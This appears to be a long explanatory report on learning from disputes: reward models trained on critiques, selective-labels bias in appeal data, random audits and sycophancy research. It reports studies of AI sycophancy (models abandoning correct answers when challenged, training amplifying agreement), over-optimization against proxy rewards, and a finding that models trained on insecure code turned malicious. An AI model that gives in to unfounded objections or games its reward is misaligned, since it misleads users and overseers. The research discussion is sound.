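5. If all its attempts choose the wrong answer, it sees the key points and the verifier's marks for one attempt and tries again. It does not see which answer people preferred.

For the deadline dispute, the key points might be that 30 days is wrong, that the policy allows 60, and that 30 days is the limit for documents. A critique that makes the first two points but omits the third scores 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. If it gets the third point wrong instead, it scores 4/(4 + 2) ≈ 0.67.

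The model that writes the lists keeps learning throughout training. On critiqued pairs, it gets a higher reward when its list ranks the reward model's attempts in the same order as the human critique would. On other pairs, its list only has to rank attempts that chose correctly above those that did not. Engineers discard this model and the verifier after training.

The researchers measured how often each reward model chose the better answer on seven benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage for two underlying models.

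| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Preference labels only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF, an earlier method that uses human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| EnGRICH with key points used only on critiqued pairs | not reported | 67.4 |

The last row, which averages the paper's individual results, matters most for an organisation with few disputes. When only the critiqued pairs received this treatment, the reward model did no better than with labels alone, which suggests that nearly all the benefit came from extending the reviewers' standards to pairs nobody had critiqued. Results improved as the number of critiques rose from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

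A language model trained against the reward model also improved. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 84.8% to 87.1%, whereas training against a reward model that had learned from labels alone lowered it to 83.7%. However, nobody had adjudicated the critiques, so if annotators share a mistaken belief about deadlines, this method would spread it to the pairs without critiques.

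### Editing what a preference model has inferred

A reward model trained on a preference pair gives credit to every difference between the answers. Suppose it scores answers by adding up three weighted features: whether the deadline is right, whether the answer apologises, and its length in units of 50 words. The handler's corrected answer is right, apologises and is 100 words longer, so the differences are (1, 1, 2). If the weights start at zero, the model initially gives each answer a probability of one half. With a step size of 1, a single training step under Bradley and Terry's formula changes the weights to

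(1 - 0.5) × (1, 1, 2) = (0.5, 0.5, 1)

Length now gets twice as much credit as accuracy. Given a correct answer and a wrong one that is 50 words longer, the model scores the correct one 0.5 lower and gives it a 38% chance of being preferred. If the handler had changed only the number, the differences would have been (1, 0, 0), and the model would have given the correct answer a 62% chance. A simple safeguard is to ask reviewers to make the smallest correction that fixes the error.

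In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct what a preference model infers about them. For many pairs of options, a language model lists reasons someone might choose either one, then condenses those reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The system then finds a direction for each dimension in the preference model's internal representation. After each choice, it shows the person what it has inferred, for example that they love emotional films. The person can confirm or remove the inference, or in another version change "love" to "indifferent". When the system next fits its weights, it balances the person's choices against these edits.

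In two pre-registered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, with 20 choices each. Restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of unseen choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with the same number of random dimensions. The edits then had these further effects:

| Type of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
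|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove an inference | +4.5 points | -0.7 points (no reliable effect) |
| Change the strength of an inference | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Participants preferred the edited summaries of their tastes in all four cases, including the one where editing did not improve the predictions, so their approval was not good evidence that the model had improved. The edits helped most when the model had seen few choices, which is encouraging for a channel that produces few disputes.

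The method suits tastes better than rules, because a person has some authority over whether they like emotional films, but a handler's opinion cannot settle what the policy allows. For chatbot answers, the paper's dimensions include conciseness, structure and clarity, and all fifteen together captured only about 6% of the variation between answers. An insurer would have to add a dimension for agreement with its written policy. The handler could then remove the inference about length and keep the one about accuracy.

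### Training, stopping and asking again

All of these methods need expert feedback, which is expensive. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how far a small amount of it can go. They call the reward model a *proxy*, because it stands in for the expert during most of the training. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Train the language model to raise the proxy's scores.
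2. Stop when further training would raise the proxy's scores but lower the expert's, which is called *over-optimization*.
3. Ask the expert for written assessments of the model's latest outputs.
4. Use the assessments to update the proxy, then resume training.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments for AI alignment research. The proxy started as a copy of the model being trained.

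In both settings, the "expert" feedback came from a stronger language model rather than a human, with Claude Opus 4.1 assessing stories and Claude Opus 4.5 assessing research plans. The model could write detailed assessments of thousands of outputs because it wasn't limited by fatigue or workload, whereas hospital staff's comments on alerts averaged 25 characters. It also judged the final results, so the experiments show how highly Opus rated the trained models' stories and plans, which may differ from how good they were.

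The researchers first trained directly on the expert's scores, which raised the scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and by 18 for research plans. This took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. They then tested methods that used fewer expert assessments, and reported how many fewer each one used and what share of the gain it recovered.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
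| Proxy with ordinary grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with rubrics written from expert feedback | Up to 35%, about 50 times fewer | About 35%, about 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on expert feedback, smaller amounts | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, about 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on expert feedback, largest amount | 100%, about 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories, but for research plans they did no better than ordinary instructions. Most of the benefit came from the first rubric rather than later revisions. Putting the expert's past assessments in the proxy's prompt as examples mostly didn't help, though for stories it worked about as well as rubrics when each topic had its own examples.

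Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's weights, worked much better. But even the smallest version for stories began with 3,000 expert assessments and added 1,500 at each update. With fewer assessments, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B at first reduced the proxy's agreement with the expert. An insurer with 50 adjudicated disputes could write a rubric from them, but these results don't suggest that fine-tuning a reward model on those disputes alone would help.

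Written feedback mattered even when the number of assessments was large. The researchers trained one proxy only on the expert's numerical scores, using as many samples as the largest written-feedback version. Over-optimization began within 200 training steps after every update, while the written-feedback version generally held up through 800-step intervals. Each update restored the score-only proxy's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again. Some of the written-feedback version's advantage may have come from its reasoning, because it reasoned in writing before giving a score, while the score-only proxy produced a number directly.

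In another comparison, the researchers gave the proxy only the expert's written feedback, without the scores. The proxy recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as when it also saw the scores. Handlers could therefore explain what was wrong without also rating each answer out of 100.

Fresh feedback was important too. When the researchers restarted training from the original story-writing model, a proxy trained only on that model's outputs did not recover the full gain, but proxies from later updates did. A model makes new kinds of mistakes as training raises its reward model score, so disputes about last year's assistant may include few of them.

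The paper covers two tasks, with only one or two training runs per method. Results varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

### Are disputes the most informative data?

Ye and Benton tested a version of the idea that disputes should teach a reward model more than ordinary outputs do, because they reveal where it is wrong. In their prompting experiments, they chose a few outputs from a pool of about 100 for the proxy's grading prompt, either at random, by how much the proxy's own repeated scores varied, or by how strongly the proxy and the expert disagreed. The selection method made no difference to how well the updated proxy agreed with the expert. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same outputs than between the averages for the three methods.

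The deadline dispute resembles an output chosen for disagreement if the reward model gave the 30-day answer a high score. The result is therefore evidence against assuming that such cases are more useful than randomly chosen ones, and against paying for disputes instead of random reviews for that reason alone. Noise may explain the result. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points when it regraded the story, so some of the largest disagreements may have been grading errors. Strong disagreements may also be unusual cases that are a poor guide to the rest.

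But the test was narrow, because each prompt could use only five or ten outputs and the researchers did not test this kind of selection with fine-tuning, which was the more effective method. Nobody checked which side of a disagreement was right, either. An adjudicated dispute could still be more informative than an unexplained gap between two scores, because adjudication removes some accidental disagreements and the dispute comes with a reason, but nobody has shown that it is.

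### When one correction spreads too far

Training on a correct ruling could teach the assistant to apply it too broadly. It might start telling customers that they have 60 days to send missing documents, or add 30 days to every limit.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied this problem with 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in some situations. One was to give code without explanations, but only when answering specific questions about Python. The researchers measured how much each training method changed a model's behaviour where the feedback applied (the middle column of the table, where scores near 1 are best) and where it did not (the last column, where scores near 0 are best).

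| Method | Change where feedback applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Train on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Train on preference pairs | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Training on preference pairs alone changed behaviour more where it should not have than where it should. C3PO adds examples that show where to stop. For the deadline ruling, it would use three sets of questions:

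- *in scope*: different ways of asking about the deadline for an appeal, each with a preference pair that favours the corrected answer
- *near scope*: questions that sound similar, such as how long a customer has to send documents
- *out of scope*: unrelated questions, such as whether the policy covers skiing

Training pushes the model towards the corrected answers on in-scope questions and towards its original answers on the others. The researchers used 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope examples for each piece of feedback, so a single sentence of feedback may need a lot of supporting data. A language model wrote the in-scope and near-scope questions, so the work took little human time.

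Using the model's original answers for the near-scope set is risky. If the assistant also gives the wrong limit for missing documents, training would reinforce that mistake. The insurer should first check these answers against the policy, since they are the most likely to involve the same confusion.

The models in this study are old, but more recent work has found stranger examples of the same problem. Betley and colleagues (2025), cited by Wojtowicz and colleagues, trained a language model to write insecure code, and it began to behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, even asserting that AI should enslave humans. That training used bad examples, whereas disputes supply corrections, but in both cases nothing in the training data shows how broadly the model should apply what it learns.

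Some corrections should not become general training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback from real chatbot conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 48% passed. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it is not vegan has stated a personal preference. At the insurer, the ruling on an appeal deadline applies to every customer with the same policy, but an extension granted to a claimant in hospital does not.

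### Mixing disputes with ordinary data

A few correct rulings can have little effect when mixed with thousands of ordinary labels. Suppose annotators who had not read the policy preferred the incorrect 30-day answer in 40 pairs, and the engineers add one pair from the dispute. If the reward model fits only these labels, it gives the correct answer a probability of 1/41, or about 2%. Counting the dispute 20 times raises this to only 20/60, or 33%, so the model still favors the wrong answer. Searching the ordinary data for pairs that contradict the ruling and relabeling them would work better. Heavy weighting also increases the effect of a mistaken ruling and makes the model more likely to memorize the wording of one question.

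EnGRICH provides the most useful evidence on proportions, with critiques for one pair in five. Li and colleagues also found gains with 3,000 critiques, or one pair in twenty. Both used thousands of critiques, and neither result gives a safe minimum for adjudicated disputes, which are scarcer but should contain fewer errors.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) suggests telling the model how reliable each piece of feedback is. An engineer might label an ordinary pair "judged quickly, without the policy" and a dispute "checked by a specialist against the policy". In use, the engineer would tell the assistant in its instructions that a specialist will check its answer, to elicit the behaviour it learned from the more reliable feedback. This would let a small set of disputes influence the assistant even when ordinary pairs outnumber them. The paper's experiments did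 not test this mixture of disputes and ordinary pairs. They used feedback that rewarded bias in one setting and agreement with the user in another.

If a fact such as a deadline may change, the insurer could leave it out of the training data. It could instead train the assistant to look up the current policy before stating a deadline, and keep the ruling in a searchable library like Amazon's.

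## What appeals miss

An organisation that trains a model on successful challenges may also use the number of those challenges to estimate how often the model is wrong. That estimate can be far from the true error rate, because people choose which decisions to contest. Some of the best data on this gap comes from Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which private insurers provide the cover that older and disabled people would otherwise get from Medicare, the public health insurance. Before an expensive service such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy, the insurer usually has to agree that the patient needs it, a step called *prior authorization*.

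Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but people also make these decisions, and the published figures do not separate the two. The figures can therefore help explain how appeals select cases, but they can't be used to judge the accuracy of AI.

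### From 9% to 98%

Successful appeals account for about 9.3% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807), and nobody reconsidered the 88.5% that went unappealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the error rate among all denials is between 9.3% (if every unappealed denial was right) and 97.8% (if every one was wrong).

In general, let a be the share of denials that people appeal, s the share of appeals that succeed, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong. Then

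error rate = a × s + (1 - a) × u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1,

a × s ≤ error rate ≤ a × s + (1 - a)

The distance between the two limits is 1 - a, the share of denials that nobody appealed, whatever the success rate. If 95% of appeals had succeeded, both limits would be higher but no closer together. At Kaiser, people appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, so the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.2%.

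Neither extreme is likely. Patients and doctors have some idea of which denials are wrong, so unappealed denials are probably wrong less often than appealed ones. If u is no higher than s, the error rate cannot exceed s, and the upper limit for 2024 falls from 97.8% to 80.7%. This assumption fails if the people with the best cases are the least able to appeal.

The lower limit is also uncertain, because a reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong, as the default rulings under the Digital Services Act show. KFF notes that a successful appeal may mean only that the original request lacked a required document. If that explained a quarter of the reversals, the lower limit would fall to 7.0%.

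### An audit found 13%, while 95% of appeals succeeded

Finding the error rate among all denials requires examining denials that nobody contested. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports such an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The audit covered a random sample of denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Specialists in Medicare's rules examined 247 eligible cases, and doctors examined those that depended on medical need. The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

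One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rule on walkers has no such limit, and the doctors concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer refused a Botox injection for incontinence, saying it lacked records of earlier treatment, although they were already in its file.

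Within three months, insurers had reversed only about one in five of the denials of care that met the coverage rules, or 2.8% of all denials. But they had reversed every such denial in the sample that someone appealed.

The findings of a later report, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), seem very different. The report covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

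Much of the contrast comes from the denominators. The 13% is a share of all denials, and the 95% is a share of the few that people appealed. Reversals make up 0.18 × 0.95, or 17.1%, of all skilled nursing denials. This is still more than 13.3%, even before counting mistakes that nobody appealed. The audit's confidence interval reaches 19.3%, so chance could explain the remaining gap, but there are other likely reasons.

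New documents probably lead to some reversals. In 2018, insurers reversed about 5.7% of their prior authorization denials on appeal, about twice the 2.8% that auditors later found to be both wrong and reversed. Perhaps many of the other reversals followed new evidence. The comparison is rough, because the auditors counted only reversals within three months and the confidence interval for their estimate runs from 1.4% to 5.7%.

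The type of service also matters. The 2022 audit covered requests ranging from scans to walkers, while the 2026 report covers a single service. The American Hospital Association reports much lower success rates on appeal for two other kinds of care after a hospital stay, 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The data are also five years apart, and insurers may have changed how they decide requests in that time.

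Finally, the rules of the appeals process affect how readily an insurer reverses a denial. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) relays a suggestion that this gives insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal. Among the large insurers in its 2025 data, 67% of appeals against standard denials succeeded in Medicare Advantage. The rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the individual insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic independent review.

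Some of the denials in the audit's 13% may have been permissible, because government guidance was too vague for the auditors to tell whether insurers could apply stricter criteria than Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low, because the auditors usually accepted a denial without a second opinion if a doctor thought the service was unnecessary, but required a panel of three to agree if the doctor thought it was necessary.

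### Selective labels

Engineers who train a model on appeal rulings face a version of the same gap. Researchers call it the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend on release only if a judge releases them, so a model trained on the results learns about the people judges thought safe enough to release. Similarly, the travel insurer gets a ruling on a refusal only if the traveller appeals, so a model trained on those rulings learns about the refusals that someone thought worth contesting.

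In medicine, the corresponding problem is *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that it can reverse a model's predictions. They trained three models to predict from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would get a stent or bypass surgery. The training data came only from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. Among tested patients, the models ranked a patient who got one of these procedures higher than one who did not 74% to 77% of the time.

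The researchers also compared pairs of patients who had no such test, where one had a major cardiac event within 30 days and the other didn't. The models gave the higher score to the patient who had the event only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The two results are for different outcomes, because nobody knows what the test would have shown in untested patients. But the researchers also produced the reversal in a simulation where they knew the truth for everyone.

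Suppose 1,000 patients have normal-looking ECGs, and 100 of them have a form of heart disease that an ECG cannot show. Doctors notice other symptoms and test 90 of these 100, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Half of the tested patients therefore have the disease, compared with 10 of the 820 untested ones, or about 1%. A model trained on the tested patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger.

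Appeals could bias the insurer's model in the same way. Suppose travellers who sent in few documents appeal only when they have strong evidence they left out. Most of their appeals succeed, and the model learns to treat having few documents as a sign of a wrongful refusal. But the travellers who did not appeal had usually sent few documents because they had nothing more to send.

### Weighting the cases that people do contest

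A standard correction gives more weight to appeals from people who seldom appeal. If a case had a probability p of reaching an appeal, it counts 1/p times. With N refusals in total, the estimate is

error rate ≈ (sum of 1/p over the successful appeals)/N

Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 travellers, some of whom have a broker to help them.

| Group | Refusals | Appeals | Successful appeals | Weight | Estimated errors |
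|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a broker | 400 | 160 (40%) | 80 | 2.5 | 200 |
| Without a broker | 600 | 30 (5%) | 6 | 20 | 120 |

Overall, 86 of the 190 appeals (45%) succeed. The weighted estimate is 320 errors among 1,000 refusals (32%), but it depends heavily on a few cases because each successful appeal in the second group stands for 20 travellers.

The method assumes that, within each group, the refusals people appeal are wrong as often as the ones they accept. This is doubtful, because travellers know things about their claims that are not in the file. Suppose that people with brokers appeal 60% of wrong refusals and 30% of correct ones. The insurer would still see 160 appeals and 80 successes, but the group would have 80/0.6, or about 133, wrong refusals instead of 200. The insurer could not detect this difference from its data. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, a similar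 kind of weighting did not prevent the reversal when it used only the information available to the model. It worked when it used the true probabilities of testing, which nobody would have in practice.

Weighting cannot correct for people who never appeal. If another 500 travellers do not know that they can appeal, their probability of appealing, p, is zero, so the weight 1/p is undefined and there are no appealed cases to apply it to. Even if the estimate of 320 errors is right for the first 1,000 travellers, the error rate for all 1,500 could be anywhere from 21% to 55%, depending on how many of the other 500 decisions were wrong.

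De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such gaps are common with selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so no data can show how they would have behaved if released. As with the child-welfare hotline, their remedy is to learn from experts' decisions where the experts agree. The equivalent for appeals would be to assume that uncontested refusals are right, but a traveller who doesn't appeal isn't giving an expert judgment that the refusal was right.

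Random assignment can narrow the range of possible error rates. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) studies cases randomly assigned to one of several decision-makers, such as strict and lenient judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and their behaviour gives information about similar defendants whom strict judges did detain. Calculating exact error rates this way requires an assumption that the researchers consider too strong, so they also derive limits on those rates, extending earlier work by the economist Charles Manski.

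The travel insurer could create a similar comparison by sending a random half of its refused travellers a letter with an appeal form already filled in. Suppose 10% of those with the ordinary letter appeal and the insurer reverses 8% of that group's refusals. Under the assumptions used for the Medicare figures, the error rate lies between 8% and 98%. If 50% of the other group appeal and the insurer reverses 20% of that group's refusals, the range is 20% to 70%. Because the letters were assigned at random, the true error rate should be about the same in both groups, so the much narrower range applies to both. It is still too wide for the insurer to tell whether a new model is better than the old one.

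### What a random audit adds

In a random audit, chance picks the cases, so it does not matter who would have appealed. If an audit of n refusals finds a share p of them wrong, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 - p)/n)

For a sample of 1,000 refusals with an error rate of 13%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87/1,000) ≈ 0.021. The true rate is probably between 10.9% and 15.1%, a far narrower range than the 88.5 points that appeals leave in Medicare Advantage. The margin is nearly the same whether the organisation issued 100,000 refusals or 4 million. Halving it would require a sample four times as large.

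The 2022 audit had a wider margin of error, partly because it had only 247 cases and partly because each case from the insurers with the most denials had to be weighted more heavily. The audit took relatively few cases from those insurers to spare them paperwork.

Auditors' mistakes can bias the estimate, in addition to any sampling error. Suppose 13% of refusals are wrong, and auditors recognise 90% of these but also mark 5% of correct refusals as wrong. They would report an error rate of 0.13 × 0.90 + 0.87 × 0.05, or about 16%. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but not this bias, so they would become more confident in the wrong figure.

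Auditors also have to decide what counts as an error. A reviewer who read only the file on the asthma claim might have upheld the refusal, because the decisive evidence was in the surgery's records. An audit limited to the file measures how well the model used the information it had. To find out whether the traveller deserved the money, auditors must be able to request documents, as the specialist did, which makes each case more expensive to audit.

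An organisation can save some of that expense by auditing only refusals that nobody appealed and combining the result with the appeal rulings. If 12% of the unappealed denials in Medicare Advantage were wrong, the overall error rate would be 0.093 + 0.885 × 0.12, or about 20%. With 1,000 audited cases, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points. This works only if auditors and appeal reviewers apply the same standard, so the organisation should also send auditors some appealed cases without telling them the ruling.

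Audits are poor at finding rare faults, however. If a particular programming error causes one denial in 1,000, an audit of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Among 4.1 million denials, there would be about 4,100 examples, and about 470 of them would be appealed at the average rate. Appeals are therefore better than audits for discovering unusual mistakes, but worse for estimating how common mistakes are overall.

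### Mistakes that favour the applicant

Almost nobody appeals a decision in their own favour. Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024. If 1% of those approvals had been mistaken, that would be 487,000 errors, more than the roughly 380,000 denials the insurers reversed on appeal. Insurers have a financial reason to look for mistaken approvals, but the appeals data cannot show how many they miss.

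This becomes a training problem if engineers learn only from successful appeals, because every correction then changes "refuse" to "pay". Suppose the travel insurer handles 10,000 claims before and after retraining its model, and the model's recommendations change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 700 |
| Wrong refusals | 130 | 40 |
| Payments | 9,000 | 9,300 |
| Wrong payments | 90 | 300 |
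| All mistakes | 220 | 340 |

The model would make over 50% more mistakes, but the insurer would see fewer refusals, fewer appeals and a lower share of wrong refusals, and might conclude that the model had improved. Failed appeals would supply some examples of correct refusals, but the wrong payments would stay hidden, like the recommendations that a clinical system has stopped making. A claims handler can challenge a mistaken payment because she also reads the assessments that lead to payment. To find out how many of these mistakes she overlooks, the insurer has to include payments in its random audits.

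### Who appeals

Appeal rates can also mislead an organisation about where its decisions are worst. KFF gives 2022 figures for three kinds of service in traditional Medicare, where the government program itself decides. The last two columns are calculated in the same way as for Medicare Advantage.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of denials | Possible error rate |
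|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% to 85.6% |
| Some hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% to 94.9% |
| Some medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% to 99.5% |

Ambulance decisions would be the first to fix if ranked by number of reversals, but equipment decisions would come first if ranked by the success rate of appeals. The possible error rates for the two overlap almost completely, so either choice could be wrong.

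Appeals also miss more errors in groups that appeal less often. Suppose a travel insurer wrongly refuses 200 customers who speak its language fluently and 200 who do not. If 20% of the fluent speakers and 2% of the others appeal, and every appeal succeeds, the engineers get 40 corrections from the fluent speakers and 4 from the others. After retraining, the model may improve for fluent speakers but keep making mistakes about the others.

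Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of skilled nursing requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommends that the government find out why. Some of the difference may have good medical reasons, but many residents presumably depend on relatives or staff to file an appeal, so a low number of appeals from them would be weak evidence that the denials were right.

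A random audit does not solve this unless it includes enough people from each group. If nursing home residents made up 5% of a sample of 1,000, the auditors would have only 50 cases. At an error rate of 13%, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. Auditors can instead sample extra residents, then give each one less weight when calculating the overall rate.

### Making appeals harder

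Organisations that receive too many appeals often ask people to do more work to appeal. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a field experiment on r/pics, a Reddit community with over 29 million users. Volunteer moderators ban people who break the rules, and banned users can appeal by sending a message. Over four months in 2022, 880 users appealed. The researchers randomly assigned 438 to the usual process and 442 to one in which a bot first asked them to fill in a form about their past behaviour and the community's rules. Moderators saw an appeal from this second group only after the user had submitted the form. Those who completed it took a median of just under five minutes.

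| | Usual process | Form required |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals made | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals made | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11.0% | 32.1% |

The form cut the number of appeals that moderators had to read by 70%, and moderators granted nearly as many as before. Users who dropped out also tended to have weaker cases, judging by a simple model that the researchers had trained on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the first message. When the predicted chance of success was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of completing the form were 40% higher. Only 9% of users whose first message was abusive completed the form, compared with 33% of the others.

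The last row of the table shows that success rates can mislead when used to measure errors. Users got the form at random, so the bans in both groups should have been about equally justified. Yet with the form, the success rate among the appeals that moderators saw nearly tripled. An insurer that introduced a similar form might see its overturn rate rise just as sharply and wrongly conclude that its model had got worse.

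The experiment is weaker evidence that the form did no harm. The difference between 48 and 42 successful appeals could easily be due to chance (p = 0.547), but so few appeals succeeded that the experiment could have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 2.5 points in favour of the form to 5.5 points against it. A 5.5-point drop would mean that the form prevented half of the appeals that would otherwise have succeeded.

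Moderators wanted to know whether the user had reflected on the ban and would follow the rules in future, not whether the ban had been a mistake. That makes many of these appeals closer to requests for a second chance than to challenges. The moderators were also reviewing decisions made by people, not by an AI system, and an insurer's customers may react differently to a form because money is at stake.

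Atreja and colleagues caution that the form may have discouraged some users for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. The form was in English, and the researchers had no data on users' first language or background. An organisation that adopts such a form could check for this by reviewing a random sample of abandoned appeals. Users abandoned 311 appeals in the experiment, and the moderators never saw them.

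## Mistaken and strategic challenges, and outputs that escape challenge

Suppose the insurer's assistant correctly tells a claimant that she has 60 days to appeal, and she objects that her broker said 90. The assistant should check the policy and repeat its answer. But if engineers have trained it only on successful challenges, the answer changed after the objection in every example, so the assistant may learn to change its answer whenever somebody objects, even when the objection is wrong.

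*Sycophancy* is researchers' term for a model's excessive tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe or want. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses *factual sycophancy* for cases where a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false. A model that learns from challenges has to revise its answers when it gets new information. Sycophancy is the same process, except that the model gives too much weight to a user's unsupported claims.

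### How often models give in

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) documented sycophancy in several AI assistants and linked it to training on human preferences. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2024, including that one, found that asking "Are you sure?" made chat models drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording. Preference training is probably not the only cause, because small models that have not had it also abandon their answers about half the time when challenged without a reason.

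More recent work also counts the wrong answers that a challenge helps to fix. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a science test. Lee challenged every answer with the same objection: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer. In the table, a short reply is at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words) and a full reply at most 1,024.

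| Model, test and reply | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, short | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | -1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, full | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU, full | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC, full | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | -1.2 points |

The first and last changes are too small to distinguish from zero. With room to reason, Qwen3-4B dropped more of its right answers but corrected so many wrong ones that the objection improved its accuracy. Lee also tried to stop the model from dropping right answers by adjusting its internal activity. With no room to reason, one adjustment reduced dropped answers from 6.1% to zero, but corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, which a developer counting only dropped answers would have missed.

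Lee's objection gave no reason, but a contestability channel requires one, and a reason can make a mistaken challenge more persuasive. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models exercises along with a wrong suggestion from the user. Performance fell by a relative 34% when the suggestion came with a justification that another model had written while making a real mistake, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. Some of the strongest models were among the most vulnerable. Persistence helps a mistaken user too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested models only on questions they demonstrably knew how to answer, and found that they gave in more often after several rounds of pressure than after one.

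### How training amplifies agreement

A reward model can learn from the people who label its training data to favour answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites Sharma's finding that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness, and shows how training magnifies a small preference of this kind.

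Suppose the assistant initially agrees with a mistaken claimant 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.3 higher than every correcting one. If the penalty for drifting from the starting point has a weight of 0.1, the model that does best in training has odds of agreeing equal to

(0.2/0.8) × exp(0.3/0.1) ≈ 5.0

so it agrees about 83% of the time. If the reward model scored the correcting answers 0.3 higher instead, the figure would fall to about 1%.

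To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took prompts in which the user states or implies something false. For each, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

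Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people favour answers that share their own mistakes. They haven't tested this. If they are right, a handler who raises a dispute should not also decide whether the assistant's revised answer is better.

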